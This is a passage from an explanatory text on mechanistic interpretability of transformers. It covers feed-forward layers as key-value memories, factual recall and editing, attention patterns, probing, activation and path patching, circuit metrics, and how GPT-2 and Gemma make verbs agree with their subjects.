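The sum over neurons resembles a memory lookup. Each neuron's input weights match a pattern, and its output weights supply the information associated with that pattern. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls the input weights keys and the output weights values. These terms have a different meaning in attention heads, because a head compares a position with other positions in the text, while a neuron compares it with a pattern fixed during training.

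Geva and colleagues tested this account on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons and found the 25 beginnings of training sentences that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every neuron. The patterns covered 65 to 80% of the texts. In lower layers, the texts often shared their last word, such as "substitutes". In upper layers, they more often shared a topic or meaning, such as television shows or a time range.

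This is good evidence that neurons respond to recognisable patterns, but it doesn't establish that each neuron stands for one thing. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and they saw only the texts that activated each neuron most.

The evidence about output weights is weaker. If a neuron stores what follows its pattern, the token it promotes most should often be the one that came next in its strongest training example. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, and the match rate rose to only 3.5% in the upper layers, though that is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A layer's output also usually depends on a combination of neurons. Between 10 and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical text, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it.

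In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues proposed a looser account, in which a neuron's output weights promote a group of related tokens rather than one particular next word. People examined the 30 tokens that each sampled neuron's output weights promoted most. In GPT-2, they could assign 37% of these tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%.

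One vector in the Wikipedia model promoted "Her", "She", "Their", "They" and "His". Such a neuron could make a pronoun more likely, but it would not be enough to determine which one, because it promotes pronouns of different gender and number together. The researchers also reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half by increasing the activations of just ten neurons, which shows that the output vectors affect what the model writes.

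Another objection is to the word "memory". In 2022, Dai and colleagues claimed that a fact can be traced to two to five "knowledge neurons". Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They studied BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. In sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", the method identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons changed the words' probabilities but had only a limited effect on which word the model preferred.

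Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Their result weakens the claim that the method finds anything specific to facts. It is less of a problem for explanations of grammar, because a pattern that links plural nouns to plural determiners is much of what agreement requires.

More recent work still uses the key-value account. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that reading feed-forward layers this way gives results similar to those of sparse autoencoders, a popular method that trains a separate network to find interpretable directions. *MemoryLLM* (2026) builds the idea into the model by giving feed-forward layers only the embedding of the current token, which makes each layer a fixed lookup by token. Such a layer could record that "keys" is plural, but at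 "cabinet" it could not use the number of the subject, which comes from context.

### How models recall facts

The most detailed experiments on feed-forward layers concern facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model should predict "Seattle", which appears nowhere in the text and must come from the weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the source with a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

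1. The clean run uses the normal sentence, and the researchers save all the internal vectors.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. The restored run repeats the corrupted one but puts back a saved vector at one place, to see how much of the lost probability returns.

They used 1,000 facts and a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers at the subject's last token brought back as much as 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at that token. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence.

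Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts by editing one feed-forward layer, a method they call ROME. They treat *W*_out as a memory that returns a vector *v* when given a pattern of neuron activations *k*. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they average the activations at its last token over several short texts to get *k*\*, and search for an output *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris". They then change *W*_out so that

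*W*_out *k*\* = *v*\*

while disturbing its outputs for other patterns as little as possible. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out the steps between subject and answer. They studied the same GPT-2 model and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, using unfinished sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple".

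First, the early layers add many facts about the subject at its last token. When the researchers converted the vector for "Iron Man" into tokens, the highest-scoring ones included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Setting the outputs of ten early feed-forward layers to zero removed about 88% of related words, whereas doing the same to attention removed less than 30%. Next, attention brings the relation, here "is owned by", to the last position. Finally, attention heads at the last position extract the fact that fits the relation.

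Attention does more than copy in this last step. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 examples, the output of at least one attention layer, converted into tokens, ranked the model's answer first, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. At the subject, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads had to select it from many candidates. In 30.2% of these extractions, the weights of some head already linked the subject to the answer. These heads seem to store facts themselves, which the key-value account attributes to feed-forward layers.

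### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested 652 facts in GPT-J and found almost no relationship between how strong the causal tracing results for a fact were at a layer and how well editing that layer worked. ROME's success had appeared to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were, in which case edits should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing results. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and the tracing results added 0.1 percentage points.

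Edits in every layer tested except the last achieved, on average, more than 96% of the greatest possible increase in the new answer's probability. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. This makes sense in a residual stream, where one large addition can outweigh many smaller ones.

They also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing facts and strengthening them, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. Tracing may still correctly identify where the information is during a normal run, but successfully editing a layer is not evidence that the fact came from that layer.

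Edits can also be narrower than they look. Niu and colleagues argue that if a model has really learned that Canada's capital is Rome, its output should also reflect that Rome is the capital of Canada, and the change should carry over to synonyms. Edits made with ROME failed both tests, which suggests that the method mainly changes which words follow which.

### The view from 2025 and 2026

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the three-step account of recall as still the usual starting point, but newer work has complicated it. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers a model needs to recall a fact. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". At the name's position, they let only selected layers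 process Merkel's vector. In the skipped layers, they inserted vectors from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most could also be retrieved through at least one other set of layers, so no single layer holds the fact. Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit works when it changes a necessary step in retrieval, wherever the knowledge may be stored. They selected whole layers, including attention, so their experiment does not measure how much the feed-forward part contributes.

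Whether attention or feed-forward layers matter more for recalling facts may depend on the model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on several model families. In GPT and Llama models, early feed-forward layers had a strong effect, as in earlier studies. In Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers had the larger effect.

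A second test did not support this, because keeping those attention layers in their corrupted state made little difference. Choe and colleagues blame the test and report that setting the outputs to zero confirms attention's role. Backup routes like those in Hochman and colleagues' experiment could also explain why the results differ. By contrast, *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that feed-forward layers contributed more than attention to factual words and distinguished them more clearly from function words.

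Some of this may apply to grammar. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) tested four model designs on facts and on word forms, such as the plural of a given noun. At the last position, information about the relation, such as "plural of", began to affect the answer in the middle layers. The model settled on the particular noun only in late layers. The prompts were short and controlled, and forming a plural on request is a different task from making a verb agree.

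### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many large models now replace each feed-forward layer with a set of smaller ones, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and selects a few of them. The layer's output is

sum of *g*ₑ(*x*) × FeedForwardₑ(*x*) over the selected experts *e*

where *g*ₑ(*x*) is the weight that the router gives to expert *e*. This adds weights without adding much computation. In the 2021 comparison that included SwiGLU, an early model of this kind had 1.1 billion weights, about five times as many as the standard model, but needed only about 6% more operations.

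The router makes agreement neurons harder to find. A neuron may be inactive because its pattern is absent or because the router did not select its expert. The two sentences of a minimal pair may also go to different experts, so a neuron active for "keys" may have no activation at all for "key". Any explanation of the difference then has to include the router. There are also more neurons to search, and several experts may have learned the same function.

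On the other hand, each neuron may be easier to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in these models have fewer unrelated meanings than neurons in standard ones, and proposes treating a whole expert as the unit of explanation. This would work best if each expert handled one kind of input, but researchers still dispute whether that is the case. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) notes that one expert can take part in several subject areas, and that some studies link the router's choices to the token's identity instead. It therefore examines how neurons specialise, both within and across experts.

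### Attention moves, feed-forward layers transform

Researchers often say that attention moves information between positions and feed-forward layers transform it. Feed-forward layers don't move information between positions themselves, but they can affect what attention moves. For example, the first feed-forward layer in GPT-2 produces the signal behind the model's attention sinks.

The summary is least accurate about attention. A head's output-value circuit can change the information the head copies, as when a head attends to "Beats Music" and writes "Apple". Similarly, a head could attend to "keys" and directly raise the score of "are", with no feed-forward layer involved.

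## What it takes to show that a component causes a behaviour

Suppose a researcher finds an attention head that, at the last token of "The keys to the cabinet", puts most of its weight on "keys". The head may well be carrying the subject's number to that token, where the model predicts the verb. But it may instead be copying the word's topic, writing a number signal that later layers ignore, or duplicating what another head already does. To rule these out, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the choice of verb changes. Methods that take less work are mostly useful for deciding what to change.

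### Attention patterns

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues examined all 144 heads in the base version of BERT, using *Wall Street Journal* sentences with labelled grammatical relations. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention from a head as that head's prediction of the grammatically related word. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always picked the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word, using whichever distance worked best.

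| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Article to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |

The results for articles and objects are striking because BERT learned from plain text without grammatical labels. The result for subjects, which matters most for agreement, is much weaker. It also doesn't apply to GPT-style models, because this head attends from the subject to the verb, which the causal mask prevents when the verb comes later. No head did well on grammatical relations overall. The best one found 34.5% of them, against 26.3% for a fixed guess.

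Another head linked later mentions of a person or thing to an earlier mention in 65% of cases, compared with 27% for picking the nearest other mention and 69% for a simple system of hand-written rules. All these figures show that some attention patterns match grammar, but BERT might not depend on those patterns.

In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this mainly on networks that read a text in both directions and then used a single attention layer to combine the word vectors into one.

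Neither expectation held up well. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Measuring importance by deleting words one at a time gave a similar result. Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights, or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, and often got nearly the same prediction. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste", a plausible explanation for its prediction, but other weights that emphasised "was" gave the same score.

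Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without changing the part of the network that computes weights, so it is possible that no trained network would produce them. When a network reduces texts averaging 179 words to one number each, many weightings will give the same number, but the one the network actually uses can still be meaningful.

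They also showed that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, a network with equal weights for all words scored 0.960 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.964 for ordinary attention, so shuffling the weights on that task reveals little about attention in general. In a fairer test, they trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. The networks managed this, though their weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found.

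Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the weights to a simpler model that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an imitating network. The original weights had therefore picked out words informative about the review. They concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to people, but that anyone who wants the one true account of what the network did should be cautious.

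The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Neither showed that one can read the cause of a prediction from attention weights alone. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, similarly recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses and interventions to test them.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerned simple classifiers with one attention mechanism, whereas transformers have many. But one problem the debate raised also applies to GPT-style models. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention was misleading because each word's vector already contained information from other words. When they used vectors that each depended on only one word, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. V-composition can mislead in the same way, because a head that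 attends to "to" may be carrying the grammatical number of "keys".

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, from a model's internal vectors. Training the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe works on new sentences, the vectors contain information about the property.

A powerful probe might learn the task by itself, though. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to check for this. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) applies the idea to parts of speech, such as noun and verb, by giving each word one of 17 labels at random and training the same kind of probe to predict them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe that does equally well on both may just have memorised words. *Probing Classifiers*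 (Belinkov, 2021) reports that linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the vector's entries, tend to be more selective than nonlinear ones.

Even a selective probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence had a singular subject, so number could not help with the task. Probes still identified the subject's number from these networks with 76 to 80% accuracy, compared with 77 to 82% for networks trained on ordinary sentences and 50% for guessing. Some of the information came from ready-made word embeddings. In a separate comparison, starting from random embeddings reduced the probes' accuracy to between 67 and 70%.

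Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned probes into an intervention. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final vectors, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always giving the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing as many random directions |
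|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Parts of speech and phrase starts were both easy to read from the vectors, but only parts of speech mattered for predicting words. BERT's accuracy was so high in this test because its input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy only from 57.7% to 56.9%. As they point out, BERT may still need that information in earlier layers. The method also leaves in place any information that a linear probe cannot find.

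### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution splits the logit difference into the contributions of the model's components. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the formula for a head with output *h* at the last position is

direct contribution = *h* · (*u*_are − *u*_is)

Here *u*_are and *u*_is are the unembedding vectors for "are" and "is". The method comes closer to establishing a cause than a probe does, because it measures a term in the model's own calculation rather than what a separate classifier can extract.

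The main weakness of direct logit attribution, apart from missing all indirect effects, is that it can make a component look important even when a later one cancels its output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines this erasure. If one head adds 2 to the logit difference and a later head subtracts 2 by removing the first head's output, both seem important although their contributions cancel. To separate their effects, the researchers ran the model again without the first head's output and recorded how the later head's output changed.

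### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output and leaves the rest of the model to run as usual. The usual replacements are:

- **Zero ablation** sets the output to zero.
- **Mean ablation** uses the component's average output over a set of reference texts.
- **Swapped-input ablation** uses its output on another text, such as "The key to the cabinet". Researchers also call this resample ablation.

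Setting a head's output to zero is somewhat arbitrary and can cause damage unrelated to the task, because later layers may have come to rely on the head's average output as a constant. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zero ablation and instead replaced outputs with their averages over reference texts. This method, mean ablation, removes only the information that varies across those texts. If they all have plural subjects, the average still contains the information that the subject is plural, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the head has nothing to do with number.

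Wang and colleagues had to avoid a similar mistake when they studied how GPT-2 chooses between two names. Every test sentence repeated one of the names, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They also took a separate average for each sentence template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

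### Activation patching

Activation patching uses outputs from one run of the model in another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which for agreement looks like this:

1. Choose two similar inputs, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet".
2. Run the model on the singular sentence and save the outputs of its components.
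3. Run it on the plural sentence, but overwrite the output of one component with the saved one.
4. Measure how the logit difference between "are" and "is" has changed.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

The method detects only what differs between the two inputs. Changing "keys" to "key" can reveal components that handle number, but not those that detect the need for a verb, since both sentences need one. Changing "keys" to "doors" reveals components that depend on which noun the subject is.

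The direction of the patch also matters. Researchers can put a component's output from the altered sentence into the original one to see what breaks the behaviour, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. They can also put an output from the original sentence into the altered one to see what restores the behaviour, which they call denoising. Suppose the model prefers "are" only if two heads both signal a plural. Noising either head breaks the preference, but denoising only one does not restore it, because the other still signals a singular. If either head is enough, denoising one restores the preference but noising one does not break it, so noising one head at a time misses both.

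Removing a component can understate its effect, because some heads compensate when another is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda report that in one study, other components made up for about 70% of a removed component's effect, though the remaining 30% was often still large enough to detect.

Denoising can also overstate the role of a late component. A neuron just before the output may depend on every earlier step of the calculation. Restoring its activation is then enough to bring back the right answer, even though none of the earlier steps worked in that run and the neuron is only part of the mechanism.

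Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, which pointed to feed-forward layers as the source of facts, is a form of denoising that corrupts the input by adding random noise to the subject. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated it with 145 pairs of facts, but replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise. The peak in the feed-forward layers was then only a fifth to a half as high. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never enters on normal text, so they recommend swapped inputs, although they don't claim that the results with noise are wrong. They also prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer, because the probability can miss components that work against that answer.

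### One head, two scores

Suppose a model has a logit difference of +3 on the plural sentence and −3 on the singular one. When a researcher patches one head's output from the singular run into the plural run, the difference falls to +1. The patch has closed 2 of the 6 points between the two sentences:

(3 − 1) / (3 − (−3)) = 2/6 ≈ 33%

Next, the researcher mean-ablates the same head on the plural sentence, and the difference falls to +0.6:

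(3 − 0.6) / 3 = 80%

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, call the first score sufficiency and the second necessity. Their sufficiency score measures how far changing one component has the same effect as changing the subject itself. Heimersheim and Nanda would call the same swap a test of necessity, because it tests whether the original output is needed to keep the answer. Here, both words have the meanings Yao and colleagues give them.

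These invented scores are inconsistent with a head that just adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, positive for plurals and equally negative for singulars. Such a head would have equal scores on both measures. With 80% necessity, it would add 2.4 on the plural sentence and subtract 2.4 on the singular one, so the patch should have reduced the difference to −1.8 instead of +1.

One possible reason is that mean ablation removed more than number, because averaging also loses anything else that varies between sentences, such as which noun the subject is. Another possible reason is that later layers resolve a conflict between one singular signal and several plural ones in favour of the majority. To distinguish these, the researcher could replace the head's output with the midpoint between its outputs on the two sentences, which removes number but little else. If the difference still falls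 to about +0.6, the loss of other information is not the explanation.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes everything that comes after the patched component, so it cannot tell which route an effect takes. Path patching changes what one component sends to one chosen target. To test whether an early head affects a later head's queries, for example, researchers can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the outputs.
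2. Run it on the plural sentence with the early head's output from the singular run, while keeping all other heads at their plural outputs. Save the later head's new queries.
3. Run it on the plural sentence again, changing only those queries, and let everything after them respond normally.

If the logit difference falls, the early head acts through these queries. In Wang and colleagues' version, the direct route can also pass through feed-forward layers, but not through other heads. They started at the logits, found the heads that affected them directly, and then worked backwards to the heads that affected those heads.

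Heimersheim and Nanda explain that path patching can separate two arrangements of heads A and B that look the same under ordinary patching, which makes both heads seem important either way. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal.

Yao and colleagues use a related method for neurons. They change a neuron at the subject and record the effect, then change it again while holding fixed the value that a particular head reads from the subject. The part of the effect that disappears must have passed through that head.

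### Faithfulness, completeness, necessity and sufficiency

The same kinds of intervention can test a whole circuit. In the formulas below, *m* is the average logit difference, *M* is the full model, *C* is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every component under study mean-ablated. *M* without *C* is the model with only the circuit mean-ablated. The definitions of faithfulness and completeness come from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

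| Measure | Intervention | Formula | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Keep the circuit, mean-ablate the rest | (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)) | 1 |
| Completeness | Mean-ablate the circuit | (*m*(*M* without *C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)) | 0 |
| Necessity | Mean-ablate the circuit | (*m*(*M*) − *m*(*M* without *C*)) / *m*(*M*) | 1 |
| Sufficiency | Give the circuit its activations from the other sentence | (*m*(*M*) − *m*(patched)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(other sentence)) | 1 |

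Completeness, despite its name, should be low, because it measures how much of the behaviour remains when the circuit is removed. If ablating everything gives a logit difference of 0, necessity is 1 minus completeness, so the invented head, with a necessity of 80%, would have a completeness of 20%.

Faithfulness and sufficiency both test whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. In a faithfulness test, the rest of the model contributes only averages, so the circuit has to produce the behaviour on its own. In a sufficiency test, the rest of the model processes the plural sentence as usual. This helps the circuit by supplying everything unrelated to number, but the circuit also has to overcome the rest of the model's preference for "are". Yao and colleagues use sufficiency because it is hard to define "the rest of the model" when the circuit is a single head.

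A circuit can score perfectly on one measure and fail another. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. One of them by itself is fully faithful, but its necessity is 0, because if a researcher removes it, the other still produces the behaviour.

Their own definition of completeness is stricter than the one in the table. For every set *K* of components in the circuit, removing *K* from the circuit should have about the same effect as removing it from the full model:

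|*m*(*C* without *K*) − *m*(*M* without *K*)| should be small

This would reveal the duplicate, because removing the whole first circuit leaves nothing in *C*, while the model still works. Nobody can test every possible *K* in a large circuit, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole groups of similar heads, and sets built step by step to maximise the difference. They also required minimality, which means that each component must make a noticeable difference, at least when certain others are missing. Without this condition, a circuit could include many useless components and still pass.

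### Automated search

Testing every component separately takes a lot of computation. The feed-forward layers of Pythia-1b have 131,072 neurons, so patching each one at a single position would take that many runs for one pair of sentences. There are even more connections between components.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the backward search with path patching. It starts at the output and tests one connection at a time by replacing the value it carries with the value from another input. If the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit. The result depends on the threshold, and also on the order of the tests when two connections do the same job. ACDC deletes the one it tests first, because the other still works, and then keeps the other because the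 output now depends on it.

Each test requires a run of the model, so ACDC is still slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all patches at once by using gradients. A gradient measures how much the logit difference *m* would change if a component's activation *a* changed slightly. Multiplying it by the difference between the two runs gives an estimate:

effect of patching ≈ (*a* in the other run − *a* in this run) · ∂*m*/∂*a*

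This takes one ordinary run on each sentence and one backward pass, the step that computes the gradients. The estimate is exact only if the logit difference changes in a straight line between the two activations. It is wrong for the invented neuron from the feed-forward layer. On the singular sentence, the neuron's input is negative, so ReLU outputs zero and a slight change in the input has no effect. The gradient through the neuron is zero, so attribution patching predicts that a plural signal from the attention head would have no effect through this neuron. In a real patch, that signal would activate the neuron and add about 1.05 to the logit difference.

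One remedy is to average the gradients at several points between the two activations, a method called integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which took ten backward passes. Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one. It computes gradients as if the model were linear around the current input, by holding certain quantities at their values in the normal run:

- In layer normalisation, it fixes the size of the rescaling.
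- In an activation function such as *z* times the sigmoid of *z*, it fixes the sigmoid.
- In attention, it fixes the attention weights.
- Where a gated layer multiplies two numbers, it gives each half of the credit.

In Arora and colleagues' tests on agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP gave better circuits than integrated gradients in almost all settings. But RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so an early head's score includes its effect on what a later head copies but not on where that head attends. A component that marks "keys" as the subject could therefore be essential and still score low.

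Yao and colleagues treat RelP scores as hypotheses to test. They rank the neurons by score and intervene on the original model to find how many top-ranked neurons they need for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. This check catches neurons with high scores but little effect, though it cannot recover important neurons that RelP ranked too low.

### Looking for a direction instead of a component

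Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses interventions to look for directions in the model's vectors, such as one for the number of the subject. In the simplest case, it looks for a direction *v* of length 1 and patches only the part of the vector along it:

*x*_patched = *x*_plural + ((*x*_singular − *x*_plural) · *v*) *v*

At first, *v* is random and the patch has very little effect. DAS then adjusts *v*, but not the model, over many sentence pairs until the patch makes the model predict the verb that fits the other subject. For more complicated properties, it can optimise several directions at once. DAS avoids the main objection to probes because it is trained to find a direction that changes the verb, rather than one from which number can be read.

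Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised a different objection in 2023, arguing that patching along a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. A minimal example is a vector with two entries. The first is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The second would affect the verb, with negative values favouring "is", but it is always 0 in normal text. Neither entry makes the model choose the right verb.

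Now suppose that DAS finds the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The plural vector is (1, 0) and the singular one is (−1, 0), so they differ by (−2, 0). The part of this difference along *v* is (−1, −1), and the patched vector becomes

(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1)

The second entry is now −1, and the model switches to "is". The patch created the connection between the first entry, which carried the information, and the second, which changed the output. Makelov and colleagues reported cases like this in GPT-2 and linked them to the puzzling finding that researchers can edit facts in layers where tracing finds little sign of those facts.

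Researchers can guard against this by patching the whole vector as well. In the example, that gives (−1, 0), and the verb doesn't change. If patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole vector, the one-direction patch has probably put the model into a state that does not occur in normal text.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because directions that give a sensible explanation can also be split into a part that later layers ignore and a part that is normally inactive. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. The reply makes it harder to dismiss a direction merely because it can be split in this way. But the two-entry example is still valid, so a direction found by DAS needs further tests, such as patching the whole vector and trying the direction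 on nouns and sentence types not used to find it.

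## How models make verbs agree with their subjects

To choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to register that "keys" is plural, carry this information to the last position, and use it there to favour "are" over "is". Yao and colleagues start from these three steps and search a real model for the components that perform each one.

Behavioural tests had already shown that language models usually manage all three. After Linzen and colleagues' experiments in 2016, researchers wrote harder sentences, with phrases or clauses between subject and verb. In 2018, Gulordava and colleagues used grammatical nonsense, so that models could not use meaning to choose the verb. Hu and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers, the family that includes GPT-2, did better than LSTMs, and larger models tended to be right more often. In 2021, Sinha and colleagues trained models on text with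 scrambled word order, which greatly weakened their preference for the right verb. Normally trained models must therefore use word order as well as which words occur together. None of these tests identified the components responsible.

### Adjacent and separated subjects in GPT-2

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* was an early search for those components. The researchers generated 300 sentence beginnings for each of several structures and tested five sizes of GPT-2, as well as Transformer-XL and XLNet. In some structures the verb directly follows its subject, as in "The athlete confuses". In others, adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause come between them, as in "The mother behind the cars approves".

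They measured how much the model's preference changed when they swapped the subject's number. If *r* is the probability of the right verb divided by that of the wrong one, the effect for a pair of sentences is

*r*(singular) × *r*(plural) − 1

When the verb directly followed the subject, the average effect was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the model's size. A pair would have an effect of about 1,000 if the right verb were 32 times as likely as the wrong one in each sentence. Because the effect multiplies the ratios from the two sentences, a few pairs with extreme ratios can dominate the average. Larger models did not have larger effects, although they choose the right verb more often.

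Next, the researchers replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its activation for the swapped subject. They averaged the effect over the 5% of neurons in each layer that had the most influence. In GPT-2, the effect kept rising towards the last layers when the subject stood right before the verb. When anything came between the subject and the verb, even a single adverb, the effect peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top.

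The researchers concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms, one of which works only when the subject and verb are adjacent. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns. XLNet lacked only the pattern for adjacent words, perhaps because training on many different word orders kept it from developing a mechanism for them.

A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 may have a single mechanism, which moves the subject's number (singular or plural) to a later position only when the verb doesn't directly follow the subject. If the verb comes directly after the subject, the model predicts it at the subject's own position, so neurons in the last layers can use the number there. If the verb comes later, changing a neuron at the subject can affect the prediction only through a later attention layer, so the effect has to disappear by the last layer.

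The researchers also compared the most influential neurons across sentence structures. In layer 21 of the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, grammatically similar structures tended to share more of these neurons. XLNet's structures shared fewer, which is odd if that model uses one mechanism for every structure. The same method gave no consistent results for attention heads, so it remained unclear how information about whether the subject is singular or plural reaches the verb.

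### A number direction in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced this step in Gemma 2B, using sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the verb, which was either "has" or "have". They paired sentences whose subjects differed in number, patched outputs from one sentence into the other, and measured how much the model's preference between the two verbs changed.

In earlier layers, the subject's number affected the verb choice through the subject's own position. Attention in layer 13 then moved this information to the last position, where feed-forward layers used it, especially the one in layer 13. Head 7 of layer 13 (L13H7) had the largest effect of any head, followed by L17H4. L17H7 made the right verb less likely.

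Someone looking only at attention patterns would have wrongly chosen L17H4, which focuses on the subject, over L13H7, which spreads its attention broadly over the sentence. L13H7 probably gets the subject's number from other words through V-composition, since the word "that" and the verb after it received information from the subject in the middle layers.

A single neuron, number 2069, accounts for most of what feed-forward layer 13 directly contributes to the choice of verb. Gemma's feed-forward layers are gated, so the neuron's activation can be positive or negative. A positive activation promotes "are" and "were", and a negative one promotes "is", "has" and "was". Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the dot product of L13H7's output and one set of the neuron's input weights. The result was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, as one would expect if the neuron gets its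 signal from this head.

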